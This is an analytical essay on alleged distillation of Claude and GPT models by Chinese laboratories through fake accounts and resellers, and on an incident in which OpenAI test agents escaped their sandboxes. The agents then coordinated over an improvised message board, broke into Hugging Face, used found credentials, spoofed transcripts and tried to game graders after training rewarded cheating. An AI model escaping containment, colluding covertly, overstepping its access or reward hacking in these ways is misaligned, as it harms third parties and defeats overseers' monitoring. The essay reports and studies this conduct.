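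According to the agencies, DeepSeek used the answers to train V3 and R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model, and Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' software engineering and customer service. MiniMax and StepFun mainly wanted coding and reasoning skills. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports an allegation that Z.AI had obtained billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The companies allegedly used resellers and shared or false accounts, which hid who was asking and bypassed the ban on use from China.

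The advisory's entries on each company list models and skills but include no logs or internal documents that an outsider could check, and some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the twelve came out after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released, but the list would still not explain how the original R1 became so good.

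The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Training on its answers would probably have been lawful. So even if Moonshot did everything on the list, some of it may not have been wrong.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research, so it was not the full cost of building the model, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

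### What Anthropic and OpenAI counted

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In February 2026 it reported 16 million exchanges, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June it told two US senators that Alibaba was responsible for more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to a letter seen by Reuters. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the number of laboratories to seven and gave counts for five of them. The last column below gives each count as a daily average.

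| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two laboratories were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so those conversations would not appear as traffic from SenseTime.

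OpenAI had already opened an investigation with Microsoft soon after DeepSeek released R1, and had accused DeepSeek in a February 2026 memo to a House committee of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, TechInformed reports. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning.

These counts measure traffic rather than training data. Moonshot, for example, allegedly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic doesn't say how many. In most of Zhipu's exchanges, Claude tidied up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the later one, so the two cannot be added together. SCSP, an American think tank that favours stronger defences against distillation, also warns in *China's Adversarial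 AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts.

Anthropic can see the requests that reach its service, so its report is good evidence that they were sent, but identifying the sender is harder. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. Such facts might well persuade a court, but Anthropic has not published the records. It also found that some accounts in a pool Alibaba used had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account alone does not show which laboratory sent a request.

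A company normally cannot see what happens to its model's answers once it has supplied them. Anthropic may have seen more than usual in this case, because some of the laboratories used Claude to build their training systems. Anthropic says SenseTime had Claude write the distillation software and monitor training runs. This makes it more credible that training took place, but it does not show how much the finished models improved.

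Anthropic competes with all these companies and wants stricter export controls on chips, and it benefits on both counts if people believe its rivals depend on copying. These interests are a reason to be more careful with its estimates of what the traffic achieved, but not to think it invented the traffic. The agencies' agreement adds less evidence than it seems to if they relied on the American companies' logs, although they may also have their own intelligence.

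The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. DeepSeek gave its fullest reply in 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. It told the reviewers that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that its base model had learned from web pages, including some with text written by other models. This is plausible. When Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, refused a request in December 2023 by citing OpenAI's policy, an xAI engineer gave the same explanation. But training on such web pages would not account for the traffic that Anthropic described in 2026.

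China's Ministry of Commerce has replied for the industry. In July, it denied that there was any evidence and said that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). After the advisory, it called distillation a neutral technique through which models learn from one another, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The ministry thus argued both that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that doing so would not have been wrong. A defendant may argue both, but neither argument addresses the false accounts.

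### How much of the ability came from the teachers

The American government has given differing impressions of how much distillation achieves. The September advisory treats it as the core of the Chinese companies' work. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the copiers cannot reproduce the full abilities of the American models. Both could be true, since a company might depend on distillation and still produce a weaker model than the one it copied.

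Distillation can work. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek described fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen-32B, on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, while the same base model solved 47 per cent after extensive reinforcement learning without distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments showed "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but gives no figures. Neither result shows what Claude contributed to a particular Qwen or Kimi model, whose developers also had large research teams, their own data and their own reinforcement learning.

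The amount of data collected also doesn't show how much it affected the model's abilities. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is only a guess, they came to about 300 billion tokens. That would be less than 1 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba said it pretrained Qwen 3. But a developer would normally use such examples late in training, when a small set of worked solutions can change how a model reasons far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

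Comparisons of American and Chinese models over time are also ambiguous. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The gap therefore narrowed mainly before most of the alleged distillation took place, and then widened. This could mean that distillation achieved little, or that the Chinese models might have fallen further behind without it, since the American models were improving too. SCSP says that "convergence does not establish causation."

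The Chinese ministry pointed to the very short time between the release of American models and Chinese ones as a sign that the Chinese companies had done their own work. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026. Fable 5 was available before 12 June, when new restrictions on it took effect, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Five weeks are too few to pretrain a large model but may be enough for a round of fine-tuning. The timing therefore suggests that K3's basic abilities did not come from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out fine-tuning on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic's September report does little to settle that question, because the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned.

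Measuring the teacher's contribution would require a comparison model trained without the teacher's answers. Only the accused laboratories have the data and checkpoints to make one, and they have no reason to publish the result. Outsiders can test whether two models seem related, but such tests don't measure how much one learned from the other. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures also do not show how much Chinese AI companies in general rely on distillation.

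### Which laws a distiller might break

Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* ("The founders of China's AI companies are politically foolish," 2026) complains that Anthropic uses "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract, creating fake accounts, and secretly forwarding users' requests. The commentary does not defend the founders, but its complaint is fair, because the law treats these acts differently and they have different victims.

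OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model, so breach of contract looks like the simplest claim. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubted that a court would enforce such terms. They observed that developers had suspended accounts but had never sued anyone for damages or an injunction over these terms. They also argued that model weights and outputs mostly lack copyright, so a developer that claims to license them may have nothing to license.

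The developer could still sue for breach of contract under state law, but federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms, because the claim was in substance about copying. Henderson and Lemley thought terms against competition were even weaker than terms against harmful use. They feared enforcing them would hold back research and competition, and wanted legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

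Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court enforced a software licence that restricted the use of uncopyrightable telephone listings, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who accept it, while copyright binds everyone. A promise not to train a competing model also restricts more than copying. So a developer has a reasonable chance of winning against a customer who accepted the terms and then trained a rival model.

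But the same reasoning makes it harder to sue a laboratory that bought answers from a reseller, because only the reseller may have accepted the terms. Damages would also be hard to set. Even at $50 per million output tokens, Fortune's (2026) price for Fable, the 300 billion tokens in the example above would cost about $15 million. A distiller could argue that it owes only this amount, minus whatever it already paid. Anthropic could answer that it would never have sold the answers for this purpose, so the price of ordinary use understates the loss. Any judgment would also be difficult to collect in China.

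Trade secret law, which forbids getting valuable secrets by improper means such as misrepresentation, fits only part of what happened. An answer that any customer can buy is hardly a secret. Claude's full reasoning is more plausibly one, because Anthropic encrypts it and shows customers a summary. There is also some precedent for treating mass collection differently. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that taking huge numbers of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer that distilled ordinary answers could reply that it was only studying a product on the market, which is lawful, but that defense is much weaker if it lied to obtain the product.

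Computer misuse law applies to how someone gains access to a computer rather than what they learn from it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to obtain information do not break the Act's ban on exceeding authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This helps an ordinary customer who trains on the answers, but not someone who logs in with stolen credentials. Anthropic says that the resellers often used stolen access keys and payment cards. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court also found a violation where a company kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked it. A laboratory that keeps returning through new accounts after a ban is in a similar position, but it would be responsible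 for the reseller's conduct only if it knew about it or took part.

Copyright is the weakest legal ground for a complaint. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so most of Claude's answers have no copyright. OpenAI's terms also give the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in the output. If a distilled answer contains a passage from a novel, the copyright claim belongs to the novelist.

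The best legal case is about fraud and stolen credentials, which concern how the laboratories got the answers rather than the training. A court that accepted it could order payment without deciding that the student model was unlawful. The users whose conversations Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded might have a stronger claim against the models than Anthropic does. Those conversations included passwords, company documents and police data, and the users did not know their conversations would reach an American company or become training material. Their situation is much closer to the cases in which regulators ordered companies to delete models.

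Without going to court, Anthropic has made its service harder to distil. According to EconoTimes, the company said in October that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 per cent and blocked fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. The agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If a provider suspects an honest customer by mistake, that customer could unknowingly pay for worse answers.

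### Whether American companies may use the models

Many companies that rely on these models had no part in any distillation. The food delivery company DoorDash gives simpler tasks to Kimi K2.6, and the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent, Composer 2, according to Fortune. Companies use these models largely because they are cheaper. A company that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $50,000 for Fable, $15,000 for Kimi K3 and $870 for DeepSeek V4.

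As of early December 2026, no general US law appears to forbid an American company from downloading one of these models and building on it. The company has no contract with Anthropic to break, and the model comes with its own licence. The main risk in a private lawsuit is probably trade secret law, which can make a company liable for using a secret after learning that someone else obtained it improperly. Since three agencies named Kimi K3 and the Qwen family in September, it has been harder for a company to claim that it had heard only rumours. But an accusation doesn't prove that a given model contains a secret, and a company that uses the model to sort customer emails is unlikely to reveal one.

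Government restrictions are a more practical concern. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report by their chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen, who had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They also admitted that the Chinese models are popular because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight model at that price. They recommended tracking where the models are used and penalizing illicit extraction, among other measures. The Record reported the same month that they also want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

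Several measures were already before Congress. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two:

- **H.R. 10670**, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", including software built on such models.
- **Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill** would bar the Department of Defense from using models associated with ten named Chinese companies, along with models "substantially derived" from them through fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

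Neither bill had become law by mid-October. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass a third bill, H.R. 8283, which targets distillation itself. None of the three appears to have passed by early December.

Hansen also wants the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to foreign companies. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for reasons unrelated to distillation, and Zhou found no new listing in response to the distillation campaigns. A listing would not by itself prevent anyone from using a model that is already public. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls did not cover distillation. A rule of 16 November stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced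 American chips remotely, and the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule may make it harder to train on distilled answers, but it does not stop anyone from collecting them.

The procurement bans depend more on a model's nationality than on whether its developer did anything wrong in making it. The defence bill would exclude a Chinese model whose developer had never distilled anything, but it would allow an American model trained on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms. Some of this is deliberate, because the sponsors are also worried about security and dependence on China. Those may be good reasons for a ban, but they don't depend on whether the accusations of distillation are true.

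The clause on derived models could also apply to American developers such as Thinking Machines, which used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model, released in July 2026. Whether Inkling would count as "substantially derived" from Kimi depends on how much that data contributed, which is as hard to measure as Claude's contribution to Kimi. The word "substantially" at least allows small contributions to be disregarded, unlike the FTC's "in whole or in part".

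Opposition has come from American businesses as well as from China. Nearly 200 start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, which welcomed their support. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that AI companies' own defences could reduce the need for government action. The start-ups also have a financial interest, but they make a serious point. A ban would immediately impose costs on companies that deceived nobody, while a Chinese laboratory would keep its model and its customers outside the United States.

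To discourage distillation, it would be better to target the laboratory's revenue, for example by restricting payments for its hosted service. Downloads of its free weights earn it no money directly, though they may help its reputation. Even so, sanctions might not be much of a deterrent. When the White House announced its plans in April, commentators at Lawfare doubted that they would frighten Chinese laboratories.

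### The charge of hypocrisy

When Anthropic made its first accusations in February, Fortune (2026) discussed them alongside the company's settlement with the authors. The Huxiu commentary makes a more general criticism, that powerful companies call training fair learning when they need other people's work and forbid it when others want to learn from theirs.

This criticism does not clear the Chinese laboratories. If Moonshot used false accounts, that was dishonest even though Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries, and Anthropic can still be the victim. But it is fair to question whether Anthropic can ask for a remedy that it would not accept against itself.

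Anthropic paid for pirating the books and kept its models. If the same approach applied to distillation, Moonshot would pay for getting Claude's answers by deception but keep Kimi. Authors start from a stronger position than Anthropic, because they own the copyright in their books and Anthropic owns none in most of Claude's answers.

Anthropic has two replies. The first is that anyone can buy a novel, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude's answers for training a rival, so the laboratories had no lawful way to get them. The second is that a distilled model competes directly with Claude. This reply has some force, because direct competition counted heavily against Ross, the legal search start-up. But Judge Chhabria saw a similar threat to the market for books, so Anthropic can't easily rely on lost sales against Moonshot while dismissing them when novelists complain. Many authors would also answer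 the first reply by saying that they never offered their novels for training either.

The Chinese ministry's charge of a double standard is weaker where it relies on American companies distilling Chinese models. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and lets others build on them, so Thinking Machines did not need to deceive anyone. The American complaint is about distilling models without permission, which an open model's licence gives to any company that follows its terms.

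A breach of terms by one American company against another would be a better test, but there is little public evidence of distillation between such companies. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They allowed only non-commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade developing competing models. According to *Wired*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking its terms, and OpenAI had been testing Claude against its own models. OpenAI replied that such comparisons were standard in the industry. The dispute did not show that OpenAI had trained on Claude's answers, and nobody in Washington proposed keeping OpenAI's models out of federal offices because of it.

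## Agents that learned by breaking into systems

Pirated books and distilled answers come from outside the company that trains on them. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's own agents took the material. The intrusion happened during a test, which does not normally change a model's weights. The agents had learned to behave this way earlier, in training runs that rewarded cheating.

### The intrusion and the unsolved tasks

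In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public. The other was a research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (closed environments meant to keep them off the internet). It also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

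The agents escaped through a shared service that supplied their software packages. They also used the service as a message board, although they were working on separate tasks and nobody had asked them to cooperate. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material about the exercises. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

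In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may be impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This fits OpenAI's explanation that agents turned to rule-breaking when honest work failed. But agents also spend longer on hard exercises, and OpenAI found that those with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The 93 per cent figure could therefore reflect difficulty, time or both.

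### How training rewarded rule-breaking

OpenAI found the same pattern in training, where agents earned rewards for copying a hidden software library and for taking control of a machine to change the time on a post. A simple calculation shows why impossible tasks are especially dangerous in training. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and the training software compares each reward with the group's average:

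advantage = reward − average reward

Training makes the steps in an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task eight times. If it fails honestly every time, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If one attempt cheats and the grader gives it a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.125. The cheating attempt then has an advantage of 0.875 and each honest attempt has one of −0.125, so training shifts the model from honest attempts toward cheating.

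On a solvable task, four of the other seven attempts might succeed honestly. The average would then be 0.625, and the cheating attempt would have an advantage of 0.375, the same as each honest success. OpenAI's method may differ in detail, but any method that rewards only results will tend to favour cheating most on tasks that honest attempts cannot solve.

OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says it cannot catch every broken tool or wrong setting at the scale of its training runs. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through the package service and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a database file left a note on the same service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own.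 OpenAI believes that agents got the idea of using improvised channels partly from legitimate teamwork training, and that rewards then reinforced the practice.

OpenAI later used AI to review the written reasoning from millions of attempts. Cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the incident, and in at least one run, so had probing of the surrounding systems. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Agents mostly cheated by finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that users sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

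Some of the rise may have come from tasks that became harder or broke more often as training went on. Somewhat better evidence that training had instilled a habit comes from July. OpenAI rebuilt the package service on 6 July and blocked the routes that agents had used. Two days later, agents running the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the first message board existed, built a second one by a different method. The habit had probably survived in the weights, although a capable model might have thought of the idea independently. Controlled experiments on reward hacking can test this kind of carry-over more directly.

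### Checking OpenAI's account

Some of what OpenAI disclosed is credible because a company is unlikely to invent failures that embarrass it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to agents that were using the board, and advised that the test could continue. But OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the behaviour had been growing during training.

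The investigation by Wijk and colleagues provides a partial check. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. According to noze, they worked without pay.

Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to find the solutions online. In Wijk and colleagues' summary, the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept cheated results. noze says they were trying to understand how the scorer worked. If that is right, removing every answer key from the internet would not have prevented the attack.

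According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements may concern different records, but only someone with access to the logs could check.

The investigation covered events up to 13 July, so it left out a second set of attacks, which hit OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR has since called for outside investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. For now, the public must rely mainly on OpenAI for the claim that cheating rose during training.

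### What happened to the stolen data

The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, parts of private data sets, and many passwords and access keys. They also took a 731-megabyte file from one user's private storage and copied it into OpenAI's research environment. Some of the stolen material passed through public pages. In one case, an agent encrypted a private archive and uploaded it in five pieces to a public data set.

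Hugging Face had already replaced at least two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI rebuilt its compromised systems. It also copied and then removed public files that the agents had stored in another company's service. OpenAI did not state in its technical report that it had deleted its own copies of Hugging Face's code and data, or that nobody else had downloaded what the agents had put on public pages.

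OpenAI may have good reason to keep some copies because investigators and courts may need them, but it could hold them as sealed evidence and promise never to train on them. The private data could have entered a model's weights only if OpenAI trained on records of the test runs. Stopping all training of the research model made that less likely for that model, but OpenAI could still train other models on the same records. The people whose data the agents took would be better protected if OpenAI confirmed that it had excluded those records from all training and let an outsider check.

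### Quarantine instead of deletion

After locking down the research model's weights and stopping its derivatives, OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage. It removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect the checkpoints. It did not announce that it would destroy them. OpenAI decides separately for each workload whether a model may run again, and sets conditions on its network access, instructions, monitoring and review. The same weights could therefore be approved for a sealed laboratory test but not for work on a connected computer.

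Quarantining the model has an advantage over deleting it, because researchers need the model to find out what went wrong. They can compare checkpoints from before and after the cheating increased, or test whether further training stops the cheating. But a quarantined model can still be stolen, and outsiders have to trust the company not to release it too early.

OpenAI's shutdown resembled the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule because it included derivatives. But OpenAI was trying to contain dangerous behaviour, not to respect the rights of an owner such as an author whose work was pirated, so a derivative shown to behave safely can reasonably return to use.

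OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol more leniently. Agents running Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data, yet OpenAI kept the model on the market. OpenAI argues that the public version has safeguards that the test version lacked. In its preliminary tests, its coding service's standard instructions and software cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is a good reason to treat the product differently from the test version. But locking up a research model without customers was also much cheaper than withdrawing Sol would have been, and a company that sets its own quarantine rules has an incentive to apply them most strictly to the models that cost it least to withdraw.

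### Astra's ancestry and release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six weeks after locking down the research model. An internal model related to Astra had taken part in the attacks of 19 July. Agents running that model found material that earlier agents had left behind, used it to regain administrator access to the package service, and then reached OpenAI's cloud systems.

OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra but was a separate model with different post-training, the stage after pretraining that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data sets and reinforcement learning only in general terms and does not name a parent model.

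"Family" could mean several things. If the two models shared only their pretraining, Astra would not have inherited habits its relative acquired in later training. It might have if they also shared a round of reinforcement learning, or if Astra learned from the relative's outputs. "Different post-training" does not rule this out, because two different training programmes can still share many tasks. A chart showing which checkpoint led to which, like the records Mukherjee and Chang want in copyright cases, would settle much of this without revealing the training data.

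OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases the case for releasing Astra on its tested behaviour, its safeguards and the monitoring of its use. OpenAI also requires alignment tests before employees can use such models widely. It therefore based the release decision mainly on behaviour, although the incident influenced which behaviour it tested.

For its best-known test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym exercises and planted a second, easier target in the systems around them. An agent could earn credit by attacking this "honeypot", but an aligned agent should understand that it lay outside the task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The system card puts Sol's figure at 55.4 per cent at maximum reasoning effort. Astra usually failed without cheating, and solved the assigned problem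 honestly in only 1.3 per cent of cases.

OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to imitate this test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, Astra's restraint carried over to a situation it had not practised. But even if a model makes no attacks in n independent runs, its true attack rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. After 1,000 clean runs, that would be three attacks per 1,000, which could add up to thousands among millions of agents. This calculation assumes that the test resembles real use, and OpenAI acknowledges that two planted targets provide limited evidence about other tasks.

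The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result with a different test. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the task's limits, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but the agents at Hugging Face got into trouble partly because they did not respect limits that nobody had spelled out.

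Astra often wrote that the institute's environment might be simulated, and it is unclear whether it would have behaved the same way in a real one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6 per cent of its runs at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning less revealing than Sol's, which weakens the kind of review that uncovered the cheating in earlier training runs.

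In general, OpenAI was right to judge Astra by its behaviour. Misconduct by a related model does not prove that Astra would do the same, and no outside owner had an obvious claim on Astra's abilities. But that relationship is useful evidence when test results are uncertain. Outsiders cannot tell whether Astra shared the training that rewarded cheating. If it did, it should have to pass more demanding tests than a model that did not.

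### What California and Hugging Face asked for

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face hack. He called the intrusion one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). According to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He argues that this makes the company a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public or interferes with its rights. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. The report mentions no request to delete a model.

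The demand for profits is disgorgement in the traditional sense, and the amount will be hard to calculate. The research model was never on sale, so it earned no revenue directly. California could try to show that the same practices increased OpenAI's profits from Sol or later models, or that OpenAI saved money by neglecting security. The cost of the missing safeguards would be easier to estimate than a research model's contribution to a later product.

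OpenAI's technical report may help the state on this point. In it, the company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That suggests a practical safeguard was available, although OpenAI could answer that it knew what to look for only after the breach. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

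In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had made his own requests, which included $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and the release of details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Either would protect the next victim better than destroying the research model, since other models could learn to do the same thing.

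### When an agent finds a password or an answer key

In the Hugging Face case, one agent found 14 users' access tokens, which work like passwords, in a public data set. It checked that they worked and posted them for other agents to use. The owners had exposed the tokens but had not given anyone permission to use them, just as a person who drops a house key has not invited the finder in. An agent should use only the credentials its user or its task provides. If it finds others, it should not repeat them, and it should tell the user so that the owner can replace them.

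At least one agent refused to join the attack because it judged another agent's uploads to be malicious. OpenAI now plans to include more material about unauthorised access in pretraining and penalise misaligned actions more consistently in reinforcement learning. It has also described graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

In the earlier example of eight attempts, an honest report that the task was impossible would then earn as much as the cheat. But the grader has to identify which tasks are impossible. If it gave a reward of 0.2 for stopping on any task and 1 for solving it, an agent that maximized expected reward without cheating would give up whenever its chance of success was below one in five. It would be useless for hard research problems, including any unsolved ExploitGym exercises that turn out to be solvable.

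So far, training has made Astra more careful than Sol in general, but not about searching for credentials, one of the habits that mattered most at Hugging Face. In an OpenAI test where agents met barriers such as a message denying them access, Sol looked for a way round in 64 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in 19 per cent. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. But Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one of the serious cases, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read workplace messages on Slack.

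Penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat can also backfire. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model trained this way learned to hide those plans and often kept cheating. A developer that finds it has applied such a penalty by accident would do better to return to a checkpoint from before the penalty than to keep training until the model's reasoning no longer mentions cheating, which might only teach the model to hide more.

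### Why leaked answers spoil a score

If an agent uses leaked answers, its score no longer measures the ability the test was designed for. Suppose a model can honestly solve a share a of the problems, and finds leaked answers to a share c of the rest. Its score is then

score = a + (1 − a) × c

A model that can solve 30 per cent of the problems and finds answers to 70 per cent of the rest scores 79 per cent. A model that can solve 60 per cent and doesn't cheat scores 60 per cent. Anyone choosing by score would pick the weaker model. Nobody can work out a model's ability from its score without knowing c, the share of the problems it can't solve for which it finds answers.

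The agents at Hugging Face did demonstrate some ability, because breaking into a well-defended company takes skill. The intrusion itself was the evidence of that ability, and a high ExploitGym score based on stolen answers would have added no further evidence. Such a score could also mislead a developer into thinking that a model can find software flaws for customers when it can only look up known ones.

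A model may also have seen a test's answers in training without doing anything wrong. OpenAI was concerned that its models had learned about old software flaws this way, so it built a new version of another hacking test, ExploitBench, from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Astra scored 100 per cent on the original and 39 per cent on the new version, while Sol fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, so memory may not explain all of the drop. But the new test is a better guide to how the models would handle unfamiliar flaws, and Astra's lead over Sol on it is good evidence of a real improvement.

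### The proposal to stop at April 2026

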